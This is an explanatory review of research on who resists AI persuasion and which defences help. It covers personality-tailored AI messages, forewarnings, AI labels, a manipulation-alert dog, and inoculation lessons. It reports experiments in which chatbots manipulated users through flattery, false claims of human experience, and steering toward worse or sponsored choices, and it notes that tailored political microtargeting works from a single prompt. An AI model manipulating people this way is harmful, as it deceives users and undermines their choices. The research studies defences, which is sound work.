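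Biddlestone's participants judged headlines soon after reading the text, and nobody argued with them. Against an AI persuader, the same lesson could backfire, because it teaches people to doubt their own position and consider evidence against it, and an AI that disagrees with them will supply that evidence. The lesson's advice to look for information on both sides would help only if people looked outside the conversation.

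### Open-mindedness in conversations with AI

Very little evidence shows whether open-minded people are easier or harder for an AI to persuade. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that studies of AI persuasion almost always report how much people were persuaded without measuring the psychological processes behind it.

In an experiment reported in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, a chatbot encouraged something like open-minded thinking by prompting people who believed a conspiracy theory to reflect on what was uncertain about it. They held the belief less firmly afterwards. The experiment doesn't show whether the more open-minded believers changed most. People can find something uncertain in almost any belief, so a dishonest persuader might use similar questions to weaken a true one.

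Costello and colleagues' experiments, in which an AI argues either for or against a conspiracy theory, are a good way to test whether open-mindedness improves discernment or just makes people easier to persuade. Researchers would need to measure open-mindedness beforehand. If it improves discernment, open-minded people should change their beliefs more than others when the AI argues for the truth and less when it argues for a falsehood. If they change their beliefs more in both cases, open-mindedness is a weakness whenever the AI is dishonest.

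### Credulity and mistrust

Gullible people and suspicious people are both more likely than average to believe conspiracy theories. *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy* (Tanzer, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) measured credulity and mistrust separately in 705 people who approximately matched the UK population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants answered questions about credulity, such as whether they were easily persuaded when they talked to others, even of things they hadn't believed before, and about mistrust, such as whether putting too much faith in what people say is likely to get you hurt.

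Belief in conspiracies correlated with both mistrust (0.30) and credulity (0.23), but each trait accounts for less than a tenth of the differences between people in that belief. A mistrustful person may come to believe in a conspiracy by rejecting the official explanation of an event, and a credulous person by accepting whatever alternative a friend suggests.

Credulous people were also worse at telling real headlines from fake ones and more likely to rate fake ones as accurate, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive reflection, education and age. Tanzer's team measured the ability to tell them apart by subtracting one set of ratings from another, but a general readiness to believe can distort this measure. Mistrust and credulity each partly explained why people who reported a harder childhood were worse at judging the headlines, but these effects were small.

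Teaching people to be suspicious could replace one weakness with another, because distrusting an official explanation helps when it is wrong but misleads people when it is right. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, call scepticism a two-edged sword and suggest that actively open-minded thinking may avoid this trade-off. An open-minded person would try to judge each explanation by its evidence.

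An AI might easily mislead a credulous person and just as easily correct them. A mistrustful person might resist both, or might distrust official sources so much that a chatbot seems more honest. Tanzer's team didn't test any of this, because their participants judged headlines and answered questionnaires.

### The Big Five

Many psychologists describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Openness to experience includes curiosity and an interest in art and unusual ideas, which is different from being willing to revise a belief. For example, someone who loves experimental theatre might never reconsider their politics.

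In *A Persuadable Type?* (2023), Nai, Schemeil and Valli tested whether these traits predict who changes their mind. They asked 1,199 Americans for their opinions on slowing the economy to limit climate change and on free trade. Each person then read an argument against their own position, presented as coming from an unbiased expert report. They rated how reasonable it was and gave their opinion again. On each issue, about 43% moved towards the argument and 48% didn't move. Of the people who moved, between a quarter and a third changed sides.

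| Trait | Found the argument reasonable | Moved towards it | Changed sides, among people who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | No clear link | No clear link | No clear link |
| Conscientiousness | More | Less | No clear link |
| Extraversion | Less | No clear link | More often |
| Agreeableness | No clear link | No clear link | Less often |
| Emotional stability | Less | No clear link | No clear link |

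The researchers had expected openness and agreeableness to make people easier to persuade. They suggest that agreeable people may have softened their opinions to avoid conflict without accepting the argument, which would explain why few changed sides.

Conscientious people liked the opposing argument more but shifted their views less, though the second finding was significant only when the researchers combined the two issues. That finding also came from comparing people who found the argument equally reasonable. If finding an argument reasonable makes people more likely to shift their views, conscientious people's higher opinion of it would offset some of their resistance, and they might not be much harder to persuade overall.

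The study has other limitations. The researchers measured each trait with only two questions and had no control group. They also left out the 8% or 9% of people who moved away from the argument, who were arguably the most resistant.

In *Talk2AI*, more agreeable and more extraverted people reported more opinion change after talking to an AI. The extraversion result partly fits Nai and colleagues' findings, but the agreeableness result doesn't. Agreeable people may be more willing to say that a conversation influenced them, perhaps because saying so seems polite. Or conversation may put more pressure on them than a written argument does, because they have to keep disagreeing with something that replies.

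### Messages matched to personality

A trait that has little effect on how easily people are persuaded could still help a persuader who knows about it to tailor a message. An advertiser might describe the same holiday as an adventure to someone high in openness and as a well-organised break to someone low in it.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, asked ChatGPT to write messages for people with particular personalities, political views or moral values. Across four studies with 1,788 people, these messages had more influence than untailored ones, on subjects from consumer products to climate action. A single short prompt naming or describing the trait was enough to produce them. People rated the personality-matched messages as more persuasive, especially those targeting extraversion or openness, and were sometimes willing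 to pay more for the product.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky did similar work on political advertising in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024). Two of their four studies tested how well the matched ads worked, and the other two showed that AI could write and check such ads automatically. The researchers describe their work in Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*. ChatGPT reworded neutral messages for people high or low in openness, and people judged the version that fitted their personality more persuasive than the one that didn't. This comparison can exaggerate the benefit of matching, because an ad written for the opposite personality may do worse than an ordinary one.

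Both teams relied heavily on people's ratings of the messages, and an ad that someone calls persuasive may not change their mind.

Later work suggests that matching messages to personality is also less reliable than these results imply. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) ran three studies with 618 people for *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*. In the first, 189 Chinese adults compared pairs of messages that GPT-4 had written for people high or low in either openness or conscientiousness. The messages promoted either flu vaccination or smartwatches, giving four combinations of trait and topic.

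Matching worked in only one of the four. Conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for conscientious readers more than other people did, by about 0.65 to 0.7 standard deviations. That is a fairly large difference in preference, but it doesn't show how much either group changed their minds. The researchers asked which message made people feel more positive and more likely to act, but they didn't measure opinions before and after.

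The model had changed the content as well as the tone. Its smartwatch ad for people high in openness described the watch as a work of art that expressed the wearer's individuality, while the ad for people low in openness mentioned health data, calls and payments. Participants as a whole preferred the practical ad. They also strongly preferred the vaccine message written for people low in openness (0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations from neutral), so matching the style to the subject may have mattered more than matching it to the reader.

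In their second study, Xu and colleagues told the model which features of the product or action to mention and let it vary only the style. Matching the style to the reader's personality then worked across several traits and subjects. In the third study, some styles again suited a subject whatever the reader's personality, such as an outgoing style for music festivals and a warm one for donations. A persuader can therefore benefit from knowing someone's personality, but only by giving the model careful instructions, and a well-chosen general message may have much of the same effect.

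Advertising research gives another reason not to overrate personality data. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had 400 people compare AI-written and human-written ads aimed at readers high in openness or neuroticism, the opposite of emotional stability. People chose the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. This shows that AI can write such ads as well as humans, but not that tailoring them to personality helped. In a second study of 800 people, the ads used general techniques such as appeals to authority or to what other people do, and people preferred the AI's versions 59.1% of the time.

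Teeny and Matz have since reviewed the research on AI-written tailored messages. According to Kellogg Insight's report on their review, *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?*, studies differ in whether they target demographics, personality or morals, but they commonly find that tailored messages do better than generic ones. The very small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from personal data doesn't necessarily contradict this, because their AI held conversations about politics, they measured changes in opinion, and their data covered people's backgrounds and views rather than personality test scores.

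None of these studies of matched messages shows that the benefit carries over to conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent experiments in which a chatbot talked with people about giving to charity. The experiments varied the chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality but did not match them to the listener. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their decisions to donate.

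## Warnings and lessons about how AI persuades

People can learn in under a minute that a chatbot may be trying to change their mind, which is easier than changing their personality to become more resistant. In two experiments from 2026, a short warning like this cut an AI's influence on political opinions by about half. Other notices have failed to reduce AI's influence, including labels telling readers that an AI wrote a text. A warning's effect seems to depend on whether people get a reason to doubt what they read and a chance to argue with it.

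### Recognising an attempt to persuade

Over a lifetime, people learn how and why others try to influence them. In 1994, the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright called this understanding "persuasion knowledge." A shopper who knows that salespeople invent deadlines may treat "this price ends today" as a sales tactic. Forewarning supplies some of this knowledge by telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them.

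Forewarning might work in two ways. According to reactance theory, people dislike feeling that someone is limiting their freedom to think as they wish, so they reject the message to reassert that freedom. They can do this without knowing anything about the subject. Alternatively, people may use the time before the message to prepare. In two experiments from 1977, Petty and Cacioppo told people about an upcoming message that contradicted their views and asked them to write down their thoughts while they waited. People thought of arguments against the message and for their own position, and it then persuaded them about three quarters of a standard deviation less than people who had received no warning. (Inoculation goes further and supplies the rebuttal.)

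*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined decades of such experiments and found that warnings had opposite effects depending on when researchers asked for people's opinions. In 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, the message moved warned people 0.38 standard deviations less than unwarned people. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, warned people had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they were about to hear.

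Wood and Quinn suggest that people who expect a persuasive message move toward its position before hearing it so that they won't feel gullible later. The shift averaged 0.71 standard deviations when people expected to hear from an expert, and there was no sign of it when they expected to hear from someone like themselves. It is often temporary, and in some experiments people returned to their old opinion once they learned the message wasn't coming. People expecting an argument from an AI that seems expert might do the same, so a researcher who measured opinions too soon could wrongly conclude that a warning had backfired.

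Warnings worked best when people cared about the subject and had time to think. In two 1992 experiments by Chen and colleagues, a warning reduced persuasion by more than two standard deviations among people with a personal stake in the issue and had almost no effect on the others, although each group had only 10 to 20 people. When an unrelated task kept people busy between the warning and the message, the warning no longer helped. This fits the idea that people resist by preparing arguments. Reactance may also play a part, because in 1975 Hass and Grady found strong resistance even after a distracting task.

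Across 17 older studies, Wood and Quinn found no significant link between the strength of a message's arguments and the effect of a warning. That is too few studies to settle the matter, but people may resist good arguments as much as bad ones once they know that someone wants to persuade them.

### A short warning before a political conversation

The best evidence that forewarning works against AI comes from Orchinik and Rand (2026), *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their opinion on a political issue before and after talking to an AI for at least three exchanges. The AI argued against each person's starting position, or for a randomly chosen side if the person was near the middle of the scale.

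Before the conversation, some participants read a general warning that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives other than informing people, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may select information to favour one side. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning plus a sentence revealing which answer the AI would argue for.

| AI persuader and subject | People in the experiment | Warning | Reduction in opinion change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
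|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 on housing policy | 1,992 | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| Grok 4.5 on one of 15 political questions | 1,216 | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| Grok 4.5 on one of 15 political questions | 1,216 | General, plus the AI's side | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |

Combining all the comparisons, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced opinion change by 48.1%, with a plausible range of about 37% to 60%. The general warning alone reduced it by an estimated 45.9%.

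Telling people which side the AI was on made no detectable difference (p = .86). People probably work this out as soon as the AI starts disagreeing with them, so they may have learned little from the extra sentence. But the intervals are wide, so a difference of a few points either way remains possible. If the result holds, a website could show everyone the same warning without knowing which side a particular chatbot is on.

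The warnings also left people's general trust in generative AI almost unchanged. On a 100-point scale, trust fell 0.83 points more with a warning than without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People seem to have become more careful in that conversation without trusting the technology less overall.

### Half of the effect, or two points

When Orchinik and Rand combined the same results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced opinion change by 2.06 points. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.42 points, so a 48% reduction would be about 4 points. The figures differ because averaging percentages weights the data differently than averaging points does.

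An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a warning halves a shift of 4 points in a large experiment and a shift of 12 points in a small one, so the reductions are 2 and 6 points. A meta-analysis gives more weight to more precise results. If the large experiment counts nine times as much as the small one, the average reduction is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 points, whereas half the simple average of the two shifts is 4 points.

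Something similar probably happened here, pulling the combined figure towards the housing result of 1.81 points. The housing experiment had hundreds of people in each comparison and averaged five answers per person, so its estimate in points was much more precise than those for the 15 political questions, which had about 80 people each. The average shift of 8.42 points is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 16.3, because the AI was far more persuasive on some subjects than on others.

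The percentage is the better guide to how much of an AI's influence a warning removes, but 48% could be too low or too high. Some of the 8.42 points may be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale, which a warning wouldn't prevent. In that case, the warnings removed more than 48% of the AI's real effect. But if the unwarned people in a small group happened to shift a lot, that group would show a large percentage reduction and count more heavily in the average, which could exaggerate the benefit.

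On either measure, people who read the warning still tended to move towards the AI's position. Orchinik and Rand tested only political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so the experiments can't show whether the warnings would help people reject falsehoods while still accepting the truth.

### Playing the part of a model in training

*Train Yourself as an LLM* tested a longer lesson called LLMimic, in which people spend about 15 minutes pretending to be a language model in training. They first predict the next word of a text, then learn to imitate example answers, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers a scoring system rates higher. They lose points for a wrong choice. They also see examples of manipulative text, put together a persuasive message about losing weight, and learn how a model can use emotion and personal details to influence someone.

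The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to LLMimic or an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then met one of three AI agents, all based on GPT-4o and instructed to use the person's demographic details. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a cause, and one helped book a hotel while promoting "featured" options.

| What the AI wanted | Success after the video | Success after LLMimic |
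|---|---|---|
| A charity donation | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no stated cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| A booking at a featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers found that LLMimic cut the odds of being persuaded by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, p = .045). The share of people persuaded fell by 11 percentage points, a smaller change than the 42% figure suggests. The evidence is fairly weak, because the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.99 and none of the three reductions was statistically significant by itself.

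It isn't clear why the lesson worked. People who took it rated their AI literacy (their ability to understand and use AI) higher, but those with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. The ratings were people's judgments of their own abilities, including whether they would notice an AI influencing them, and people may be poor judges of that. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the lesson and the video, so lower trust can't explain the difference either. The persuasion examples in the lesson might have acted as a forewarning, in which case the technical material on training may have added little. Comparing the full lesson with the persuasion examples alone could test this.

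A lesson that makes people reject scams could also make them reject good causes. The share of people who agreed to donate to Save the Children was 6.7 percentage points lower after the LLMimic lesson than after the video, but this difference could easily be chance. Those who did donate chose larger amounts after the lesson, $71.81 on average compared with $62.54. Averaged over everyone the charity's agent talked to, the amount was about $50 per person after the lesson and $47 after the video. For the agent that gave no cause, it was about $11 after the lesson and $20 after the video.

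This pattern is consistent with the lesson improving discernment, but it is weak evidence because only 11 people in each group paid the agent with no cause, and participants knew that nobody would take real money. The researchers acknowledge that the lesson seems to build general resistance and may weaken legitimate appeals.

### Labels and warnings that failed

Several governments have proposed or passed laws requiring labels on AI-generated content, partly in the hope that people will read it more critically. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels with 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message by GPT-4o supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model had written the message, told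 others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

The messages moved people by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. People who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label. Inattention doesn't explain the result, because 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it. Older people moved about 3 points less when they thought the author was an AI rather than a human, but this difference was only just significant.

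Other studies have found that people rate a message or its source lower when they believe an AI wrote the message. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they believed an AI had written them, especially compared with arguments supposedly from a human expert. In another, people who learned that advice came from an AI rated the source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

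Even a warning about bias can fail. Some writing assistants suggest how to finish a sentence, and a company could make those suggestions favour one side of an issue. In an early test with 1,506 people, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found that such an assistant changed both what people wrote about social media and what they said they believed afterwards.

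In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in two experiments with 2,582 people and added warnings. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and few people noticed its influence. Telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

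### Knowledge of AI as a predictor

There is little sign that people who already know a lot about AI are harder to persuade, even though lessons about AI can help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, neither people's expertise in AI nor how often they used it predicted whether they gave in. In Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, people who felt knowledgeable about AI were more likely to give in.

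In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 813 people in China discuss genetically modified food with a chatbot based on the DeepSeek-V3 model. Average attitudes towards the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a 7-point scale, even though every participant saw a notice saying that an AI had generated the answers and asking them to "discern carefully". The notice didn't prevent persuasion, but we can't tell whether it reduced it, because the study had no comparison group that didn't see the notice.

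Among the 556 participants who considered the food risky, those who rated their knowledge of AI higher became more favourable after the conversation (p = .042), while those with more experience of AI changed less (p = .007). Xi and colleagues suggest that knowing how AI works makes people more comfortable with it, while frequent use teaches them that it makes mistakes.

A simpler explanation is that people's starting attitudes differed. In this group, people with more knowledge of AI began with less favourable attitudes and so had more room to move, while people with more experience began with more favourable ones. Across the whole sample, knowledge of AI had no significant effect on attitude change. Resistance was also not clearly good here, because the chatbot was telling people that approved genetically modified foods are safe, which is the scientific consensus.

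Familiarity with persuasion may not help much either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, people whose work or studies more often involved selling, negotiating or promoting ideas were easier to persuade. Each extra point on a 7-point scale of such experience raised the odds of giving in by about a quarter. Perhaps people who often persuade others are more comfortable when someone tries to persuade them. Knowing that persuaders commonly use logic, emotion and credibility had no clear effect. People may need to recognise an attempt at persuasion as it happens, which general knowledge doesn't ensure.

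### Why some warnings help

The studies differ both in what they told people and in what the AI was doing at the time.

| Study | What people learned | What the AI did | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | A model may want to persuade and may select information | Argued in a conversation | Fell by about half |
| *Train Yourself as an LLM* | How training shapes a model, and how models persuade | Asked for money or promoted a hotel | Fell by 11 percentage points |
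| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI wrote the message | Supplied one fixed message | No detectable change |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | Suggested words as people wrote | No detectable change |

An AI label identifies the author but doesn't reveal a motive. Readers who think of AI as well informed and neutral have no reason to become suspicious when they learn that an AI wrote something. The word "expert" in Gallegos and colleagues' label may even have made the message more credible. Orchinik and Rand instead warned people that the AI might be selecting its evidence, which is a specific reason for doubt.

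People may need more than the knowledge that an AI wants to persuade them in order to resist it. Advance notice did not make people more resistant in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's conspiracy experiments. However, those people had no particular reason to expect one-sided evidence, and the AI had strong arguments because the theories were mostly false. It would be excellent if warnings weakened poor arguments more than good ones, but the two sets of experiments differ too much to show that they do.

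It is harder to explain why warnings did little against the writing assistants, because people did learn that the suggestions were biased. The writing task may be the reason. Someone talking to a chatbot reads an argument and can object in the next turn, whereas someone writing with an assistant is busy composing and sees a few words that would finish the sentence. Those words give the writer little to argue against, and a writer who accepts them has made the argument in their own text. Warnings also did little for distracted people in the older forewarning experiments.

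Differences in precision also make the contrast between AI labels and warnings look sharper than it is. Gallegos and colleagues' results don't rule out that an AI label reduces opinion change by up to 1.7 points, close to the 1.81-point reduction from Orchinik and Rand's warning on housing policy. But 1.7 points is only about 18% of the total shift, well below the share that the warnings are estimated to remove. The clearest test would keep the AI and topics the same and randomly vary whether people learn that it is an AI, that it is meant to persuade them, or that its evidence may be one-sided.

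Researchers also don't know how long a warning's effect lasts. Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the message came within 15 minutes of the warning, and participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments read the warning just before the conversation. A dishonest persuader has no reason to display such a warning, so in everyday life people would have to remember one they had read elsewhere.

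### Alerts during the conversation

Software could warn people at the moment an AI tries to influence them, so they wouldn't have to remember an earlier warning or lesson. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) tested a program that puts a cartoon dog beside the chat. The dog barks when a separate AI model detects a manipulative message. The model looks for five tactics: flattery, favouring a brand, pretending to have human experiences, introducing topics the user didn't raise, and encouraging something harmful.

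In the study, 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic to try to steer the person's next decision. In the trip task, for instance, it described one hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, although the favoured hotel had lower ratings and cost more.

| Protection | Steered decisions in which people followed the AI |
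|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss produced a statistically significant reduction in how many chose the worse hotel, from half of the participants without protection to 13% of those who saw these alerts. The researchers had expected alerts that required a written reply to work best, because writing should make people think. People may have found the reply annoying and rushed through it, but the difference between the two kinds of alert could be chance. With only 30 people per group, the study could also have missed a real benefit from the briefings.

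The alerts changed people's decisions without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could mark any message they found manipulative, but 80% never marked any of the ten scripted messages, and none of the protections significantly changed that. People who saw the dismissible alerts also didn't report more manipulation afterwards. They may have reconsidered a choice when an alert appeared without concluding that the chatbot was manipulating them.

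Spotting a tactic doesn't guarantee resistance to it either. Participants marked false claims of human experience more often than any other tactic, but still followed the AI's suggestion 73% of the time when it made such claims. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of people noticed that an AI was steering them towards sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels didn't significantly reduce the steering's effect. In another experiment, people who recognised the steering still often chose the promoted product.

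False alarms are a further problem. People in the group with dismissible alerts saw 28 chatbot messages, and the dog barked at about 13 of them. The researchers had not planned any manipulation in roughly four of those 13. The compliance figures cover only the decisions that the chatbot tried to steer, so they don't show whether the barking discouraged people from following good advice. Research on computer security warnings has found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, so people could soon start to ignore a dog that barks at nearly half of all messages.

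## Inoculation and the habit of arguing back

Inoculation gives people a reply to a misleading argument before they meet it, whereas a warning gives them a reason to resist but leaves them to work out the reply. They see a weakened version of the argument or technique together with a rebuttal, so that they can resist a stronger version later. In experiments with essays and headlines, this usually helps people recognise manipulation and sometimes helps them judge what is true. Nobody knows how well it works against an AI persuader, and people seem to argue back less when they think they are talking to a machine.

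### Rebuttals learned in advance

William McGuire, who later proposed the model of reception and yielding, developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination. A vaccine carries a germ too weak to cause illness but strong enough to set off the body's defences. McGuire thought that a weak attack on a belief might similarly prepare a person to resist a stronger one.

Suppose a teacher wants students to go on believing that seat belts save lives. The teacher starts with a threat, which is a warning that people will try to change the students' minds and might succeed. The teacher then presents a weakened argument against seat belts, perhaps one sentence claiming that a belt can trap a driver in a burning car, and rebuts it by pointing out that few crashes cause fires and that a driver wearing a belt is more likely to stay conscious and get out. Some inoculations also have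 the students practise by rebutting another argument themselves.

In 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested the idea on beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. They expected such beliefs to be fragile because people have never had to defend them. On a 15-point scale, average agreement was 12.6 among students who read no attack on the belief and 6.6 among those who read an attack with no preparation. It was 7.4 among students who read arguments for the belief before the attack, and 10.3 among those who first read weak attacks with rebuttals. The rebuttals prevented about 60% of the drop in agreement, and the supporting arguments about 13%.

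Students who read a ready-made defence resisted persuasion better than students who had to write their own, perhaps because people find it hard to defend a belief they have never heard questioned.

Inoculation can also protect a belief against arguments that the lesson never mentioned. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, notes that a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains confirmed this "umbrella protection". The average benefit of inoculation in that meta-analysis was around 0.4 standard deviations, close to the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for a warning alone. The advantage of adding rebuttals to a warning may therefore be modest, but the comparison is uncertain because the two figures come from different experiments on different subjects.

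Komissarov, who teaches courses on using AI, argues that telling students about AI's mistakes is like giving McGuire's students supporting arguments, and that students instead need to be fooled by an AI when little is at stake. The evidence is informal observation of classes, without a comparison group. The argument fits the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which students discounted a bad AI adviser only after seeing its errors, though learning to distrust one adviser is different from learning to rebut it.

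### Lessons about techniques

A lesson about seat belts protects beliefs about seat belts, but nobody can write a lesson for every false claim. So researchers have more recently taught people to recognise techniques that appear in misinformation on many subjects.

In the online game *Bad News*, players run a fake news operation and win followers with tricks such as stirring up fear and inventing conspiracies. In 2019, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden reported that about 15,000 players rated posts using these tricks as less reliable after the game than before it. The study only compared the same players before and after the game, so it can't show that producing misleading content builds more resistance than just seeing it, though Komissarov takes it as evidence for this. It also had no control group, so it can't rule out that rating posts twice made people more critical.

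The same research group made 90-second videos on techniques such as emotional language, scapegoating and false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options). In a 2022 field test, they showed the videos as adverts to about 5.4 million YouTube users, for roughly $0.05 per view. Within a day, some users got a one-question quiz, which 22,632 people answered. Those who had seen a video were about 5% better at recognising the technique, a small gain from an unusually cheap defence.

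Recognising a technique is different from knowing whether a claim is true, and researchers have disagreed about whether inoculation helps people tell true claims from false ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of inoculation games found that players became more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. A later, larger reanalysis by Simchon and colleagues found that players did get better at this and were no more suspicious. The larger analysis is the better guide to the effect of the average lesson, though some lessons may still not work.

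One such lesson taught people to spot emotional manipulation. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (2024), Pennycook and colleagues ran five studies with 7,286 people. Some of the true headlines and some of the false ones used emotional manipulation. The lesson made people better at noticing the manipulation but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Discernment improved only when the researchers also reminded people to think about accuracy.

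A headline about terrified families fleeing a wildfire is emotional but may be accurate. If true and false stories use a technique equally often, spotting it doesn't help a reader tell them apart. Lessons on techniques can improve discernment only if false claims use those techniques more often, or if people who spot one look more closely at the claim.

### The misinformation playbook

Guo and colleagues tried to base such a lesson on what misinformation contains. They used an AI model to label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, in 51 languages, and sorted the results into 13 groups of strategies. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories, appeals to fear and made-up information tended to appear together. But most of the claims were false or misleading, so these counts don't show whether true claims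 use the strategies less.

The researchers then randomly assigned 749 Americans to one of five groups, which received:

- no briefing (155 people)
- only a reminder that a persuasion strategy doesn't make a claim false (155)
- an accuracy prompt, which asks people to consider whether claims are true (154)
- the playbook, which described the 13 groups and how they combine (140)
- the playbook and the reminder (145)

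People in the two playbook groups also practised identifying the strategies used in three claims and got feedback. Everyone then rated how believable they found 20 claims, of which 7 were true and 13 were falsehoods written by an AI.

The main measure was the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims on a 1-to-7 scale. Compared with no briefing, the gap was 0.23 points wider with the playbook and reminder, 0.12 points wider with the accuracy prompt and about 0.09 points narrower with the reminder alone. No two of the five groups differed significantly, including the group that received the playbook without the reminder. The playbook and reminder did slightly improve AUC, the chance of rating a true claim above a false one.

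The playbook and reminder helped mainly with unfamiliar claims, where they widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 points for familiar ones. Guo's team had planned this comparison in advance, and the difference was statistically significant (p = .0004). Readers who don't know the facts can't judge a claim directly and have only its presentation to go on. However, people reported their familiarity after the briefing, which might have affected their answers.

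It is also unclear how much people used what they had learned. People who had a briefing named one of the strategies in 4.1% of their explanations for how they rated false claims, compared with 1.3% for people without one. Only 85% of the people who started a playbook briefing finished the study, compared with 92% in the other groups, so those who remained may have been more motivated.

The reminder may matter more than its own result suggests. Guo's team gave the same briefings to AI models that rated claims while imitating American adults. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated true claims at 5.26 without a briefing and 4.82 after the playbook alone, while its ratings of false claims didn't fall. Adding the reminder reversed the drop for true claims. The human participants showed no such drop, with or without the reminder.

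The playbook can also help a persuader. When Guo's team gave it to an AI that wrote false claims, simulated readers' believability ratings rose from 2.68 to 2.94. Briefing those readers more than cancelled the increase. The test involved no people, so it doesn't show which side would benefit more in practice.

### Fading and boosters

Rakoen Maertens and colleagues have done the main research on how long these lessons last. In three experiments from 2021, people played *Bad News* or Tetris and then rated headlines. In one experiment, with 151 people, the researchers tested everyone at regular intervals, and the effect of *Bad News* lasted at least three months. In another, with 194 people and no regular testing, the effect was no longer significant after two months. Repeated testing may have refreshed people's memory of the lesson, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the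 two schedules.

A larger set of five experiments, with 11,759 people, followed in 2025. Written lessons and videos could still work after a month, while the game's benefit faded faster. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson slowed the decline. Forgetting seems to be an important reason protection fades, so a short reminder every few weeks may be more useful than a longer first lesson.

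These experiments measured how people judged posts and headlines. Nobody has measured how quickly the protection fades against an AI persuader, which someone might encounter months after a lesson.

### A persuader that answers back

McGuire's students faced a fixed written attack, whereas an AI persuader can answer a rebuttal. If a student points out that few crashes cause fires, a chatbot can concede the point and bring up chest injuries from seat belts, with figures the student has never seen. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability to change arguments from turn to turn as a reason why defences designed for fixed content may not carry over to conversations. Umbrella protection may help somewhat because it covers new arguments, but researchers have found it mainly with fixed messages.

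MIT Sloan describes a study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a language model's advice on a business case. The more they challenged the model, the harder it defended its original answer. People who argue back against an AI may therefore need several good rebuttals, not just one.

People also write far less than the AI does. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an earlier report of the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, reports that participants wrote about 120 words per conversation in all four experiments. The AI wrote about 820 words in the first experiment, roughly 7 for each of the participant's, and about 2,580 in the last, which used newer models, or more than 21 for each. The typical conversation in the last experiment took less than ten minutes, too little time to rebut every claim in that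 much text.

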